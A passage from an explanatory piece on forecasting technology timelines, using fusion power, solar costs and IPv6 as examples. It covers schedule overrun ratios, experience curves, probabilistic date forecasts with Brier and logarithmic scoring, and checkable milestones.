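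Another way to measure accuracy is to compare how long projects took with how long their planners expected. EUV lithography took 3.1, 3.5 and 3.5 times as long as people expected in the three early forecasts. ITER was planned to take ten years and is now expected to take 28, a ratio of 2.8. Commonwealth Fusion Systems allowed seven years to finish SPARC and now expects breakeven after nine, a ratio of 1.3. The last two ratios can still rise.

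Commonwealth's original date for power on the grid, 2033, is seven years away. Multiplying seven by the middle ratio, 3.1, gives about 22 years, or 2048. The lowest ratio gives 2035 and the highest 2051. These five ratios are a poor reference class because three come from one technology and all five come from projects that drew attention because they were late. A proper class would include large physics machines that opened on time. The calculation still shows how a forecaster can take a company's plan seriously without accepting its date.

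### Experience curves

Forecasters who want to know when a technology will be cheap enough to spread can often use its price history. In 1936 the American aircraft engineer Theodore Wright reported that the labour needed to build an aeroplane fell by a steady percentage each time the number built doubled. Wright's law, or the experience curve, applies this to costs in general. Böhnlein and colleagues write it as

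cost of the nth unit = cost of the first × (1 − x)^d, where n = 2^d

Here x is the learning rate and d is the number of times production has doubled.

A related method plots cost against the calendar year instead of the number built. The two methods give the same result if production grows by a steady percentage each year. Farmer and Lafond (2016) tested the calendar version on 53 technologies in *How predictable is technological progress?* They repeatedly took only the data up to some past year, forecast the later costs and measured the errors.

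They modelled the logarithm of cost as a steady fall plus a random jolt each year. In the simplest version of the model, the typical error in the logarithm is

K × √(τ + τ²/m)

where K is the usual size of a yearly jolt, τ is the horizon and m is the number of years of past data. The τ under the root comes from future jolts, which partly cancel out. The τ²/m comes from having misjudged the steady fall, an error that repeats every year. Suppose K is 0.15 and there are 20 years of data. The forecast would typically be wrong by a factor of about 1.5 after 5 years, 2.6 after 20 and 5 after 40. Farmer and Lafond found that an extended version of this formula described the errors well across their technologies. A forecaster can therefore state in advance how far to trust the forecast, which few of the forecasters in the accuracy studies did.

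Solar power is the best-known case in which this approach would have beaten the experts. Way, Ives and colleagues (*Empirically grounded technology forecasts and the energy transition*, 2022) collected 2,905 projections of how fast the cost of solar installations would fall between 2010 and 2020. The average was 2.6% a year and none was as high as 6%, but costs fell by about 15% a year. Over ten years, the average projection implied a fall of 23%, while the real fall was about 80%.

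The International Energy Agency, which advises governments, made a similar mistake about quantity. For years its main scenarios showed annual solar installations levelling off, while actual installations kept rising. The agency describes these scenarios as conditional on particular policies, but many readers took them as predictions.

Solar forecasters had decades of prices to work from, but fusion forecasters have none because nobody has sold a fusion plant. Without past prices, m is zero in Farmer and Lafond's formula and the error is infinite. Wright's law has the same problem, since it starts from the cost of the first unit and needs the costs of several more to estimate the learning rate.

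The number of plants that would have to be built before costs halved depends enormously on that unknown rate.

| Learning rate | Plants needed to halve the cost |
|---|---|
| 5% | about 11,700 |
| 10% | about 96 |
| 15% | about 19 |
| 20% | about 9 |
| 30% | about 4 |

The published cost studies for fusion imply a learning rate above 30%, well above what fission plants have achieved. Forecasters can therefore use an experience curve to work out what would have to be true for fusion to become cheap, but they can't yet use it to predict when that would happen.

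Experience curves are little help in forecasting IPv6 adoption either, because most devices already include the software for free. Forecasters therefore fitted curves to the share of users who have IPv6.

### Probabilities over dates

Most of the forecasts in these studies named a single year. Tetlock and colleagues recommend a more informative format, in which the forecaster first gives the probability that the event will ever happen and then the dates by which it becomes, for example, 25%, 50% and 75% likely. The website Metaculus similarly collects forecasts of dates as probability distributions.

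Suppose one forecaster gives fusion a 25% chance of reaching the grid by 2036, a 50% chance by 2045 and a 15% chance of never reaching it. A more optimistic forecaster gives it an 80% chance by 2036. If fusion hasn't reached the grid by then, their Brier scores for that date, where lower is better, are 0.06 and 0.64. If it has, the scores are 0.56 and 0.04. Either result gives people some evidence in 2036 about whom to trust on 2045.

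The Brier score is lenient towards people who almost rule out an event that then happens. If fusion arrives in 2036, someone who had given it a 1% chance scores 0.98 and someone who had given it 10% scores 0.81, a fairly small difference. Tetlock and colleagues prefer a logarithmic score for rare but important events. It is minus the natural logarithm of the probability given to what happened, so the same two forecasts score 4.6 and 2.3. A sceptic who is certain that fusion will never work would get an infinitely bad score if it did.

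Forecasters also have to keep their probabilities consistent across time horizons. If a technology that hasn't arrived yet has the same chance of arriving every year, someone who gives a fusion plant a 10% chance within five years should give it 19% within ten years and 41% within 25. In Tetlock's data, most people who started at 10% or more raised their later figures too little. The yearly chance should normally rise for a technology under active development, so their later figures would be even further too low.

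### Milestones that come due sooner

A forecast for 2045 can't be fully checked until then, but splitting it into stages allows part of it to be tested sooner. Tetlock and colleagues imagine two people in 1997 who both gave an 18% chance that North Korea would have the bomb in ten years. One thought the regime had a 20% chance of surviving and, if it did, a 90% chance of building the bomb. The other thought it had a 90% chance of surviving and, if it did, a 20% chance of building the bomb. The regime's survival would have favored the second forecaster, even before anyone knew whether it would build the bomb.

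A fusion forecast can be split the same way. Suppose two people each put the chance of a Commonwealth power plant by 2035 at 18%. One gives SPARC a 90% chance of passing breakeven by the end of 2028 and a plant a 20% chance if it does. The other gives 20% and 90%. If SPARC succeeds, the first should raise the chance of a plant to 20% and the second to 90%. If it fails, both should lower it to close to zero, and the first will have made the larger error about SPARC.

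Allyn-Feuer and Sanders split their forecast for human-level AI into steps, gave each a probability, and invited readers to put in their own numbers. Readers can dispute the 16% they gave to the cost of running such an AI falling below $25 an hour separately from their final estimate of 0.4%. Most of the steps share a 2043 deadline, however, so readers can see where they disagree sooner than they can find out who is right.

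A milestone is also useful only if reaching it would change the probabilities of later steps. A new record triple product alone would not change them much. Several fusion milestones are due in the next few years, and the forecaster needs to define a precise test for each one now.

| Milestone | Current date | What the question has to specify |
|---|---|---|
| SPARC passes breakeven | 2027 | More fusion energy released than heating energy put into the fuel |
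| Polaris produces net electricity | None; originally 2024 | More electricity out than the whole machine uses |
| Orion supplies the grid | 2028 | A minimum amount of electricity, and whether the plant must produce a surplus |
| ITER begins research operations | 2034 | Which parts must be in place |
| ITER burns deuterium and tritium | 2039 | A minimum fusion power and duration |

Someone also has to check the forecasts afterwards. Muehlhauser found no sign that anyone connected with the best-known long-range forecasting exercises had ever scored them, and forecasters who don't expect to be checked have little reason to be careful. Forecasters who give the same year for a commercial fusion plant could have quite different track records by 2030 if their other forecasts had agreed wording and a named judge.
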